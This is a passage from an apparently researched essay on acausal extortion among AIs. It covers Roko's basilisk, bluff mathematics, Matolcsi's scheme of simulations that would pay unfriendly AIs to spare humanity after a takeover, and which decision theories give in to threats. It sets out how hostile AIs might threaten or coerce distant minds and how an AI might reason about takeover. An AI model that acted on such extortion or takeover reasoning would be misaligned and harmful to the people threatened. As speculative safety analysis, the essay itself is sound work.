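If g = 10 and c = 2, then d, the target's chance of detecting a bluff, must be above 20%. If d is only one in a billion and c is still 2, g must be more than two billion.

Some frightened people reply that even a tiny chance might be enough to make an AI follow through on its threat. According to a commenter in a recent LessWrong thread, someone asked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in 10²⁴. He answered, "Flatly: yes." The AI would know that the person had no way of checking.

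*Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly argues that your brain would have to simulate an AI in great detail to strike a specific, conditional deal with it. Vaguely imagining the AI isn't enough. Raemon would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying.

This is the clearest case of an argument that may not carry over to a superintelligent friendly AI. Such an AI might have the equivalent of a planet-sized brain, and its d could be close to 1. Yudkowsky granted that two AIs might come to trust each other if they had enough knowledge and both badly wanted to cooperate. He doubted that the target of a threat would make the same effort, since doing so would give the blackmailer a reason to be sincere.

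That difference in motive remains when both parties are superintelligent, but it gives limited protection. A friendly AI that studied distant AIs to trade with them would learn most of what it needed to recognise a sincere threat.

Acausal extortion might also need less knowledge than a full simulation would provide. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that simulation is an inefficient way for distant civilisations to reach agreements. If each simulates the other, it must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on. Short proofs about what the other would do avoid this regress. If such proofs are possible, they could presumably establish the sincerity of threats as well as offers.

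Critch's picture also offers some reassurance. He expects each civilisation to deal with a society of others instead of a single partner, and to consider which norms that society would broadly accept. A commenter in the recent thread thought these might include one against extortion, because carrying out threats wastes value that everyone could have shared. A hostile AI that broke the norm might lose its other trading partners.

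Such a norm would probably protect a friendly AI better than it protects us. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, while a friendly AI would be one of the adults. But the norm would have to cover the people the friendly AI cares about, since a threatener would harm them rather than the AI. Nobody has shown that distant AIs would agree on this, and Raemon calls the subject unsettled.

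### For every threat, an opposite one

A well-known objection to Pascal's wager is that for any god who would punish you for not believing, you can imagine another who would punish you for believing. The same objection works against imagined AIs. If one AI would punish you for failing to help create it, a rival might punish you for helping.

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, gives the example of a man who buys books to appease an AI he has imagined. Nothing outside the man's imagination connects him to this AI, and he could just as easily have imagined one that hates books. Even if an AI that wanted him to buy books existed, it would have no obvious reason to pick him out from everyone who has ever imagined an AI. It would also have to expect him to think of it rather than one of its rivals, and to guess that it wanted books.

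In the recent thread, a user who was frightened of acausal threats argued that the imagined demands do not cancel out. You can't predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but you can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen. Similarly, you might understand very little about a future AI and still expect it to want to exist. An AI that punished people for not helping to create it would then be more likely than one that punished them for helping.

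Another user asked which AI this was supposed to be. Many different AIs might come to exist, and making one more likely makes the others less likely, so each would have the same motive to punish people who helped its rivals. The frightened user suggested that AIs indifferent to people might threaten us together, since nearly all of them would want to exist. The answer was that these AIs would probably differ from one another as much as they differed from friendly ones, so they would have no special reason to ally.

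The frightened user was right that not knowing the probabilities doesn't make them equal. But an imbalance gives you a reason to comply only if it is large enough and you know which way it goes. Let q₁ be the probability that an AI will punish you for refusing, q₂ the probability that one will punish you for complying, H the harm in either case and L what you lose by complying. Leaving aside any further threats that compliance would encourage, you should comply only if

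(q₁ − q₂) × H > L.

If H is 1,000,000 and L is 10, q₁ must exceed q₂ by more than 1 in 100,000. Imagining a worse harm reduces the required gap but gives no evidence of which probability is larger.

The wish to exist also does little to explain why an AI would threaten people in other branches. A hostile AI in another branch already exists there, and nothing we do could have helped create it. It might want people here to build an AI that shares its goal, but AIs with other goals would likewise want people here to build AIs that share theirs.

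In a different thread, someone worried about an alien in another branch that controlled a superintelligence, and thought the many-gods reply made matters worse. If for every choice there were some distant being who would punish it, you would be punished whatever you did. A commenter answered that beings who want to influence you gain nothing by threatening you if you don't know what they want. The worried person suggested that the demand could be anything, even which flavour of ice cream to order. But if you don't know which flavour the alien prefers, the threat can't affect your order, so the alien has no motive to make it, and only an AI with reversed values would do the harm anyway.

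The many-gods reply is weaker for a superintelligent friendly AI, which might be able to estimate how common different kinds of AI are and what each wants. Such estimates would be very unlikely to balance exactly. The AI could still find that many threateners made incompatible demands. This would be a good reason to adopt a general policy towards threats, but adopting one would be a way of addressing the problem, not dismissing it.

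### A chain of doubtful conditions

Acausal threats require many things to be true at once. One commenter in the recent thread listed five conditions for a future AI to punish a particular person from its past:

1. Enough information about the person survives for the AI to recreate them.
2. The AI thinks that doing so is worth the resources.
3. It cares enough about what that person did to punish them, when it could use the simulation for something else.
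4. It is the kind of AI that punishes people who can no longer affect anything.
5. No other AI stops it.

The commenter's best guess for the whole chain was 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The frightened user thought that responding to the threat would almost certainly change the probability of something significant by more than 1 in 1,000. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, a modest disagreement about each one is enough to produce a gap of this size:

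| Probability of each condition | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 25% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 32 |

The conditions are probably not independent, because an AI that found it worthwhile to recreate people from its past would be more likely than most to have a reason to punish them. The frightened user also denied that the first condition was necessary, arguing that an AI might simulate roughly similar people who couldn't tell they were simulated. The chain is still a good reason to think the threat is unlikely, but the final figure depends heavily on guesses.

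Another commenter tried to avoid guessing at the conditions by counting possible minds. If there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ kinds of being you might trade or exchange threats with, and each of them has as many to consider, then you and any one of them are a negligible part of what the other has to think about. Using even a minute amount of energy on the question would outweigh the expected gain. If this argument were sound, it would apply to superintelligences too, and would rule out acausal trade along with acausal threats. But it assumes that no kind of mind is much more likely than any other. The frightened user objected to this assumption, and two AIs built by people in branches with a recent common past would have particularly good reason to reject it.

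Some of the assumptions apply only to Roko's scenario, including the assumption that people build the AI that punishes them. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if he had ever expected a design to punish people this way, "I would just build a different AI instead". People in our branch can't choose which AIs people build in other branches, so this defence doesn't work against an AI that already exists in one.

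A threat to a friendly AI from another branch depends on several conditions all holding. The many-worlds interpretation, or something like it, must be correct. A hostile AI must exist in another branch and have a goal that extends to our branch. It must follow a decision theory that makes such threats seem worthwhile, and each AI must be able to predict the other. The hostile AI must also expect the friendly AI to give in.

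Greater intelligence on both sides makes mutual prediction more likely, but it doesn't make the many-worlds interpretation true or give a hostile AI an interest in our branch. If many branches exist, an unlikely kind of AI may be real in a small share of them. A friendly AI that weighted branches by their measure would then give the unlikely AI's threats little weight, but perhaps some. It also couldn't dismiss a threat only because it depended on a long chain of assumptions, since a small probability of a vast harm can still matter.

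### Could belief make the threats work?

In April 2026 the frightened user responded to several of these points with a longer argument that acausal threats might work on some humans. The user claims that a person would not need to model a whole superintelligence, because most of the AI's mind has nothing to do with its decision to make a threat, and that decision might rest on simple reasoning that a human could follow. The user also argues that many people stay afraid however often others reassure them, so some would probably comply, which would give the AI something to gain. The AI could also save resources, on this account, by carrying out its threats in only a small, random share of the universes where it exists.

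The next part of the argument is about people who have already thought about the threat in depth. It may be too late for them to commit to refusing. The conclusion is therefore that someone who gave the threat even a 0.1% chance of being real should comply, because sufficiently severe suffering outweighs everything else.

The best answer is still that the AI could bluff. If people comply out of fear and can't check whether the AI would follow through, they will comply just as much if it wouldn't. The AI then gets everything it wanted from them without carrying out the threat. Fear might lead people to give in to an imagined threat, but it gives no AI a reason to make a real one.

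The user anticipated a version of this objection, that an AI might work through the simple reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind, as a human would, and then ignore the result. The user replied that if the AI could logically ignore it, the human must have been wrong to find the reasoning sound. The user thereby conceded the point, because a person who knows only the simple reasoning can't tell whether the AI would have a further reason to reject it.

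Having thought about a threat also doesn't force anyone to give in. A commenter in the earlier thread said that people choose to create an incentive for acausal extortion when they act on their thoughts about it, and recommended not doing so. A person who only starts refusing now may be late, but an AI that predicts people well enough to make a sincere threat would also predict a late refusal.

LessWrong readers voted the 2026 post down to a score of −8, which shows that they disliked it but does not refute it. One commenter gave better grounds for rejecting it: the argument is mostly about how bad the outcome would be and takes too little account of how unlikely it is, when a rational choice has to weigh both. The commenter also suggested investigating the question by writing out an agent, as a computer program or at least in outline, that reasons its way into believing an acausal threat.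 Anyone could then check each step to see whether the agent had good grounds for believing that the threatener existed and for giving it so much weight.

That test could reveal more about a friendly AI than about humans, because an AI might choose by following an explicit decision procedure and most people do not. If the simple part of a threatener's reasoning were enough, as the user claimed, a friendly AI would also need less knowledge to recognise a threat, so the knowledge requirement would protect it even less.

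### Whether people should work on it

A more practical argument for dismissal is that people who want AI to go well should spend their time on something else, whether or not the threats could work. The commenter who suggested writing a program thought that other problems in aligning a superintelligence were much more real and urgent. Another commenter, replying to Raemon, said that many questions would matter enormously if anyone could do something about them, but are unimportant in practice because nobody knows how to start.

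*Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds a dilemma. If acausal threats are dangerous, thinking about them exposes you to the danger, and if they aren't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This is sensible advice for someone already distressed. Raemon suspects that such people are often in a loop of anxiety that further explanation makes worse, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist or psychiatrist. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. This is good evidence that interest in the subject doesn't have to lead to fear, but it can't show that the threats would fail.

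The dilemma is less convincing as advice to researchers, because it overlooks that some kinds of thinking about threats may be safe and useful. For example, a researcher can study which decision theories can resist threats without modelling any particular hostile AI.

Discussing the subject may also harm the reputation of alignment research, as Christiano warned about a related concern. The writer Peter Hurford has argued that promoting too many strange ideas at once makes people less likely to accept any of them. Since the 2010 ban, many outsiders have known LessWrong mainly for Roko's idea, which suggests that the harm is real. In response to this kind of caution, the writer Ozy Frantz has argued that strange ideas can also attract people who are open to unconventional thinking. This is a reason not to hide the subject, but researchers trying to persuade governments or computer scientists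 to take alignment seriously would still be wise not to begin with it.

Studying acausal threats now takes up limited human thought and could hurt the reputation of a research field. A friendly AI that governed our future would have far more capacity for thought and no such reputation to protect, so it could study the question more easily. The commenter who worried about what happens after people develop AI thought that fully understanding acausal threats would require solving philosophical problems that we probably can't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. This is a good reason to leave most of the work until later, but a weaker reason to leave all of it, because we may have to choose the AI's decision theory before then.

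## What other branches add, and how common hostile AIs would be there

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, a hostile AI that people could have built but didn't may exist in another Everett branch, with real people in its power, whereas if ours is the only history, it has no victims. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about the interpretation, so a friendly AI might have to decide what to do without knowing whether those people exist.

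### Possible, uncertain and real

People who discuss hostile AIs in other branches often run three claims together:

| Claim | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| A hostile AI is conceivable | Someone can describe one without contradiction |
| We are uncertain whether people will build one | Our evidence doesn't settle the question |
| One exists in another branch | Events in that branch led people to build it |

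A LessWrong commenter used the example of a computer program to show how the probability we give an outcome can differ from the share of branches where it happens. The program runs for ten minutes and should print 63, but a bug makes it print 62. While it runs, its programmer might think either answer equally likely. But it prints 62 in practically every branch that splits off during that time, because the bug was there from the start. Similarly, whether people build a hostile AI might depend on something already fixed, such as how hard it is to give an AI good values. We could then be 50% sure that people will build one even if they do so in nearly all future branches, or in hardly any.

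Another commenter replied that almost anything happens in some branch, however unlikely it is. In their example, a computer makes a mistake only if cosmic rays flip 200 of its bits, and each flip has a probability of one in a trillion. The chance of all 200 flips is 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰, so the world's computers would together make such a mistake about once every 10²³⁷⁰ years, but it still happens in some branches. Chance has far more room to affect the development of AI than the operation of a computer.

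Both commenters can be right. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, a hostile AI almost certainly exists in some branch, but that doesn't determine how much weight a friendly AI should give it. Suppose the friendly AI counts a harm as a loss of a trillion units and multiplies that by the measure of the branches where the harm happens. The loss is a billion at a measure of 1 in 1,000, but effectively zero at 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰.

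For an AI that treats measure like probability, a 1% chance that people will build a hostile AI is as bad as a hostile AI in 1% of branches. But once people have built a friendly AI, it can conclude that the hostile AI they might have built instead never existed only if there is a single history. If there are many, that hostile AI is still harming people in other branches.

This difference matters less to an updateless AI, which judges its policies by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It might take account of a hostile AI that it now knows isn't real. In a discussion of David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), one commenter rejected this reasoning and said they cared intrinsically only about the real world. An AI that agreed would have no reason to consider the threat unless other branches, or something like them, were real.

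### Whether the branches must be quantum ones

Threats between AIs that can never meet don't require quantum branches. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies a large enough universe with many agents, including theories with a single infinite space. Turchin also allows that friendly and hostile AIs might be in different parts of an inflationary multiverse, where expanding space keeps regions apart.

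Quantum branches provide two things that other large universes might not. The first is a measure, which could be used to compare how common different kinds of AI are. Infinite space could contain infinitely many AIs of each kind, and it is unclear how to tell which kind would be more common. Matolcsi acknowledges this problem with simple counting. The second is a shared past. Distant galaxies might contain alien AIs, but an AI built by people we know could exist only in a branch that split from ours recently or, if space is infinite and varied enough, in a region that happens to match ours.

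### What a nearby branch makes easier

Suppose people in another branch build a hostile AI five years after their branch splits from ours. The AI could have almost everything published before the split, including plans for friendly AI and debates about which decision theory such an AI should use. Our friendly AI would have the same material and would also know something about the mistakes people here nearly made. Each AI could therefore form a better idea of the other than of an alien AI.

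Shared history is much less useful for predicting what happened after the split. To benefit from a threat, the hostile AI would have to predict how a friendly AI responds to threats, which might depend on design choices made in those five years.

Even if two branches split recently, their AIs can't contact each other or check what the other did, and ours can't reach the victims to rescue them. It can only try to influence what the hostile AI does to them, or try something like Turchin's relief through copies.

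### Paying unfriendly AIs to spare people

Researchers have examined this kind of influence in detail in a mirror image of the threat, where friendly AIs in some branches pay unfriendly AIs in others to spare people. Matolcsi developed Nelson's 2007 proposal into the following offer:

1. Humanity builds a friendly AI and comes to control a large part of the universe.
2. People use some of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool a young AI.
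3. If an unfriendly AI takes over a simulated society, the simulators watch what it does. It can alter its own code so that it will never harm the people and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, the simulators give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms the people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before altering its code, it gets at best a server to run on.

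An unfriendly AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out being in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people costs it one planet if it is in the real world and gains it ten if it isn't, so it should spare them when

10 × q > 1 − q,

which means that q must exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi did not want the offer to be a threat, so he insisted that even an AI that refused should be glad to have existed. Soares objected that an AI that cared about the experiences of all its copies would still see the offer as a kind of threat, because it would be better off if nobody had made the offer. He also thought that an AI that cared about the outside world would ignore the number of simulations and consider only its total possible gain. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an ideal reasoner, which would value a million simulations that each give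 ten planets the same as one that gives ten million planets. He wanted many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less ideally, as people do.

For an ideal reasoner, then, the value of the offer depends on measure. We ignore the differences between unfriendly AIs for now and assume that friendly AIs win in a share w of the branches and give up P planets in each. Sparing people is worthwhile for an unfriendly AI when P × w > 1 − w. If w is 1%, P must exceed 99. If w is one in a million, P must be about a million, which is still very little for a civilisation that controls many galaxies.

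An unfriendly AI that spared people might have to delay its expansion into space as well as give up the planet, and the delay might be the larger loss. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien rivals, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks enough people would contribute to offer ten times that in return.

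It is uncertain whether they would keep the promise, because they would no longer be in danger themselves. A commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, a vow the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only one part in 100 million of the fortune. The commenter replied that this fraction could matter much more to future people who had a use for every planet.

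### How quickly the payment shrinks

Soares's main objection was about measure. Replying to an earlier version of the idea, in comments that Matolcsi quotes, he said that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not think that it succeeds in 20% of branches. He guessed that the outcome was "grossly overdetermined".

If success requires n even-odds quantum events to go the right way, only 1 in 2ⁿ branches, by measure, succeeds. Soares estimated that with 75 such events, the survivors would struggle to get a single star for the other branches even if they traded away all their matter. The table assumes that the survivors control 2⁷⁵ stars, about 4 × 10²², so that with 75 events they could get exactly one.

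| Lucky events needed | Survivors' share of the measure | Most they could buy for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 4 × 10¹⁶ stars |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 34 million stars |
| 75 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 1 star |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | one 34-millionth of a star |

The Earth has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass, so if only matter counted, survivors could still trade for a planet when success required about 93 lucky events.

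Matolcsi replied that the branches need not have split from ours recently. A civilisation that split off 200 years ago might also want to save us, and a lot can change in that time. Soares thought that survivors who split off at the last moment would be nearly the same people as the victims, but very rare. Those who split off long ago would be far more common, but they would have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to choose ours.

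Soares's opponents used his own work on AI safety against him. Suppose, one argued, that the risk from AI would be one part in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A single quantum event 35 years earlier could have decided whether someone equally useful was born, so one event could change humanity's chances by about 1 in 10 billion. That is trillions of times more than 1 in 2⁷⁵. If the chances were as low as 1 in 2⁷⁵, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets. The commenter admitted that the argument was rough, because it averages over worlds where Soares's work matters and worlds where it doesn't.

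Soares answered that 75 events was the point at which survivors could no longer offer enough in trade for a star, not his estimate of humanity's prospects. He agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could begin 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. If humanity was doomed as things stood in 2024, his best guess was that saving it from then on would take more than 75, but he wasn't sure. So the objection is strong against survivors who split off at the last moment, but much weaker if they split off a generation or two earlier.

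### Knowing whom to pay

Soares also doubted that survivors could identify the AIs they needed to compensate. Some unfriendly AIs might want paperclips, and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposed that survivors choose recipients at random. If there were a million equally common kinds of unfriendly AI, each surviving civilisation would pick one kind and give it the full compensation, so each kind would be compensated in a millionth of the surviving branches. This would be a fair return, because each kind would also have taken over in only a millionth of the branches lost to unfriendly AIs.

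But the survivors have to choose among civilisations with non-negligible measure, and they could imagine endless plausible ones with almost none. Soares compared this to a gas that began in one corner of a box and has long since spread out. Plausible arrangements of the particles today are easy to describe, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

Soares argues that each bit of information the survivors lack about the real recipients halves what they can offer them. He guessed that the survivors would lack at least 50 bits even after using a star's worth of resources on the problem, and he thought 1,000 quite possible. If only one in a billion related branches survives, that has the same effect as lacking another 30 bits. The total would then be at least 80 bits, so the survivors couldn't offer enough to trade for a star.

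Matolcsi answered that the unfriendly AI is just as ignorant. If friendly AIs win in half of the branches and each runs two simulations, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. Learning its planet's gravity or its maker's name won't change that estimate, because the AI can't tell whether such details are more likely in real history or in a simulation.

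Soares disputed this at first, but he changed his mind while the two were privately working out the terms of a bet. He conceded on Matolcsi's post that simulators could watch for real aliens about to build an unfriendly AI nearby and simulate those instead of invented civilisations. He also agreed that even if the simulations were inaccurate, AIs that couldn't tell the difference should take the offer, because they would control more in total. He called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". Another commenter thought he had been right originally, because most invented civilisations would have so little measure that an AI in a realistic world should still expect to be real.

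Soares still doubted that the payments would save us. He thought failures were probably correlated across branches, which would leave few survivors to pay, and that aliens with strange purposes might outbid those survivors for any record of us that the unfriendly AI kept.

### The same sums for a threat

A threat reverses these roles, with the unfriendly AI trying to influence the friendly one. Suppose that friendly AIs have measure F, threateners have measure H, and all of them weight what happens in a branch by its measure. Let L be what a friendly AI loses by complying and D the harm it would prevent. Leaving aside any further threats that compliance would encourage, it has a reason to comply only if

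H × D > F × L.

If threateners have a millionth of the measure of friendly AIs, a threat gives them leverage only if the threatened harm is more than a million times as bad as the loss from complying. That is a weak safeguard if a hostile AI demands a few uninhabited stars and threatens billions of people. If threateners have only 1/2⁷⁵ of the measure of friendly AIs, even a hostile AI that used every star it could reach would have very little leverage.

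Rarity has the opposite effect on the threatener's incentives. It gains something in every branch where a friendly AI complies, but bears the costs only in its own. With the earlier symbols, the threat pays when

F × p × g > H × ((1 − p) × c + m).

If g = 10, c = 2, m = 1 and H is a millionth of F, the probability of compliance (p) needs to be only about 3 in 10 million for the threat to be worth making. A rare threatener could therefore have a strong motive to make a threat that a friendly AI has good reason to ignore, though the threat still fails if p is zero.

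A threatener may also identify its counterparts more easily than the survivors would. It doesn't need to know exactly which friendly AIs exist, because it can threaten beings that nearly all of them would care about. But the friendly AIs would have to work out what it wanted in return.

### How rare hostile AIs might be

Turchin assumes that hostile AIs are very rare because they arise from mistakes like the misplaced minus sign, and he excludes AIs that are indifferent to people from the comparison. The assumption is plausible for AIs with reversed values, since hardly anyone would build one on purpose.

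It does not show that threateners are rare. An AI that wants only paperclips could become a threatener without any reversed sign if it cared about other branches and expected threats to work. Turchin recognises that paperclip-makers might use harm to bargain with friendly AIs, but he thinks this would work mostly when both are in the same physical world. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has given in to the threat in Roko's scenario. Friendly AIs would understand such threats much better than people do, so people's behaviour is weak evidence of how these AIs would respond.

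Indifferent AIs could be very common. A commenter on Matolcsi's post guessed that evolved beings end up controlling half of all resources, and also considered a figure of 1 in 1,000. If unfriendly AIs control the rest, they have between 50% and 99.9%. Suppose one in a thousand of them makes threats. Threateners would then control between 0.05% and 0.1% of all resources. If AIs with reversed values controlled one part in a million, threateners would have at least 500 times as much. All of these figures are guesses.

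Turchin also argues that if we are typical observers, our ordinary lives are evidence that hostile AIs don't have most observers in their power. The table shows how strong this evidence is for someone who initially considers three possibilities equally likely.

| Share of observers in hostile AIs' power | Chance of an ordinary life | Probability after observing one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.7% |
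| 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% |

The argument nearly rules out hostile AIs holding 99% of observers but leaves 50% quite possible, as Turchin acknowledges. It barely distinguishes between smaller shares, because an ordinary life has a probability of 99% if hostile AIs hold 1% of observers and 99.9999% if they hold one in a million. Yet a friendly AI would give the harm 10,000 times as much weight at 1% as at one in a million.

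We may also be atypical observers, since we live before anyone has built a superintelligence. Turchin notes that similar objections apply to his argument. The argument is even weaker as evidence of how common threateners are. A threatener that gets what it wants has no reason to harm anyone, so there could be many successful threateners and very few victims.

### Norms among many civilisations

Critch thinks norms across a society of distant civilisations matter more than deals between pairs of them, and that each civilisation could help shape those norms, partly by refusing certain kinds of trade. He expects respect for boundaries, which means crossing them only with consent, to be among the most widely shared norms. His examples of boundaries include a person's skin, a family's fence and a country's border. By the same norm, a distant civilisation should get our consent before filling our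 part of the universe with copies of itself.

Payor's lemma, a result in logic, gives one way to construct the short proofs that Critch prefers to simulations. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. Suppose everyone can prove that if there is a proof that "x is provable" implies x, then x holds. Then they can prove x in six lines.

The lemma makes agreement at a distance easier to understand, but it doesn't favour good norms, since it would work equally well if x were "everyone makes threats". The case for expecting peaceful norms therefore depends on Critch's claim that most civilisations would prefer them. He strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey such norms automatically, and he doesn't regard them as a solution to AI safety. One reader suggested that the more powerful a being is, the less it needs to cooperate.

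A norm against threats could still deter some AIs, because breaking it might lose them trading partners. In the earlier example with an even chance of compliance, the threatener expected a profit of 3, so losing trade worth more than 3 would make the threat unprofitable. But other civilisations couldn't observe a threat and would have to infer that an AI had made one. The norm would also do little to deter an AI with few trading partners to lose. Critch's argument is a reason to expect fewer threats from AIs that depend on trade, but it doesn't show how many AIs do.

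### Cooperation between similar reasoners

Oesterheld's case for cooperation begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike receive the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting one another. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while anyone who answers D gets $5. Each person receives $38 if everyone answers C, but $5 if everyone answers D.

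Answering D pays you $5 more, whatever the others do. Oesterheld still recommends C when the players reason similarly enough, because your choosing C makes it more likely that the others do too. If your choice raises each other player's probability of choosing C by δ, you expect to gain $38 × δ from them and give up $5, so C is better when δ is above about 13%. With two million other players, δ need only exceed 1 in 800,000. Even weak similarities could therefore matter in a multiverse with a huge number of agents.

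In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it nearby. It can reduce suffering a little more, for a gain of 1, or create a happy society with art and science, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. If it creates the society, an agent elsewhere who cares about art is more likely to relieve suffering there. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their goals.

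Some hostile AIs have a reason not to make threats. If an AI reasons like many others, its decision to make threats is evidence that the others will threaten what it values. Carrying out threats wastes resources, so the group would do better if none of them made any. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not accept this argument, but it would also have no reason to carry out a threat in another branch.

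That leaves AIs that accept one kind of link and not the other. A hostile AI might think a friendly AI could predict it well, which is enough to make a threat seem worthwhile, without thinking its own choice was correlated with those of AIs that might threaten it. Soares makes the related point that AIs using logical decision theories cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. Oesterheld's argument also gives an AI with reversed values little reason to cooperate with a friendly AI, because whatever one gains from the harm, the other loses.

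Similarity among paperclip-makers could even make threats more common. If one concludes that friendly AIs will comply, the many others that reason like it will probably conclude the same and make threats too. If friendly AIs predictably refuse, all these paperclip-makers would decide against making threats. The number of threateners in other branches therefore depends partly on how friendly AIs respond, so it can't be estimated just from how often people make mistakes in building AI.

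## Whether a friendly AI would reason in the way the threats require

A hostile AI in another branch can influence a friendly AI only if the friendly AI gives some weight to what distant minds predict about it. The friendly AI's decision theory largely determines whether it does.

### One threat, four theories

Suppose, with invented numbers, that our AI loses 10 by giving the paperclip-maker the few uninhabited stars it wants, and counts the threatened harm as a loss of 100. The paperclip-maker first estimates whether our AI would comply, and commits to the threat only if it expects compliance. It then models our AI more closely and does the harm only if this closer model predicts that our AI would refuse. The estimate and the closer model are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent.

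Under causal decision theory, our AI chooses by comparing what its acts would cause. Giving up the stars can't change anything in the other branch. If the chance of the harm is h either way, our AI loses 10 + 100h on average by complying and 100h by refusing, so it refuses whatever the value of h.

Under evidential decision theory, the answer depends on what our AI already believes. If it is convinced that the paperclip-maker has committed itself, complying is good news, because it means the closer model probably complied too. The average loss is 11 if our AI complies and 99 if it refuses, so it gives up the stars. But if it has not yet worked out whether there is a threat, keeping the stars is better news, because it suggests that the paperclip-maker expected a refusal and never committed itself. Harm would then occur only if the first estimate was mistaken, so the average loss is only 0.99.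 An evidential AI might therefore have a reason to avoid finding out about threats.

Timeless decision theory treats our AI's decision as the output of a computation that the paperclip-maker's model also runs. The 2010 version doesn't choose a whole policy in advance, so its answer seems to depend on what our AI treats as fixed. If our AI treats the paperclip-maker's commitment as fixed, only the closer model varies with our AI's decision, and our AI gives in. If the paperclip-maker's first estimate also depends on that decision, refusing prevents the threat, and our AI keeps the stars.

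An updateless AI compares policies before it considers any particular threat. It refuses to give in, even after it becomes convinced that the threat exists.

| Decision theory | Average loss from complying | Average loss from refusing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10 + 100h | 100h | Refuses |
| Evidential or timeless, with the commitment settled | 11 | 99 | Complies |
| Evidential, before it knows of a threat | 10.99 | 0.99 | Refuses |
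| Updateless | 10.89 | 0.99 | Refuses |

The easiest target is therefore an AI that accepts acausal links but takes the threat as given.

An evidential AI also has a weakness that doesn't depend on threats. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove a lesion you had, so giving it up for that reason would be a mistake. An evidential AI could make the same mistake about other branches. Suppose that cautious civilisations tend to build AIs that give up stars easily, and also tend not to build hostile ones. The AI might then give up stars because doing so suggested that fewer people were suffering elsewhere, even though nobody had demanded anything.

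Functional decision theory avoids this by distinguishing a predictor, which models the agent's decision, from a lesion, which doesn't. Some versions of evidential decision theory also recommend smoking, but they recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. (This is the puzzle mentioned earlier, in which a predictor fills one box only for people it expects to leave the other behind.)

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think he chose the wrong example. Lewis used Newcomb's problem, where functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory without sharing its fault, so they offer a new case. If they are right, designers have a reason unrelated to threats to avoid a purely evidential AI.

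### When the target might be a copy

An AI that follows causal decision theory ignores the paperclip-maker because nothing the AI does can affect the other branch. That reasoning fails if the paperclip-maker predicts the AI's choice by running a copy of it. The AI making the choice might then be the copy, whose answer affects what happens in the paperclip-maker's branch.

Suppose the closer model is a full copy, and let q be the probability our AI gives to being that copy. If it is the copy, refusing causes a harm of 100. If it is the original, complying costs it real stars, a loss of 10. A causal AI therefore complies when

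q × 100 > (1 − q) × 10,

which means that q must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that thought itself equally likely to be the copy or the original would give in.

The threat in this example doesn't depend on the AI fearing for itself, because the harm falls on people in the paperclip-maker's branch. A threat to harm the copy would work in a similar way on an AI that cared about its own future. But if our AI is sure it is the original, harm to people elsewhere gives it no causal reason to comply, however much it cares about them.

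The effect of a copy's refusal also depends on why the paperclip-maker runs the copy. If the paperclip-maker is deciding whether to make a threat, refusal causes it not to make one, but if it is deciding whether to carry out a threat, refusal causes the harm. A causal AI that couldn't tell which kind of copy it might be would have to weigh both possibilities.

A hostile AI might predict ours without simulating it in detail, by proving something about its code or reasoning about it in outline. If no simulated copy faces the choice, our AI can't be a simulated copy, and it has no reason to comply if it follows causal decision theory. So to influence an AI that follows this theory, the hostile AI must use the computing power needed to simulate it in detail and convince that AI that it has done so.

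### Building an AI that ignores acausal links

Designers could therefore block many threats by giving a friendly AI causal decision theory and strong confidence that it is not a copy. Arbital makes the related point that distant superintelligences pose no such danger to an agent incapable of "considering logical decision theories in the first place". Such an AI could refuse distant threats without needing a definition of blackmail.

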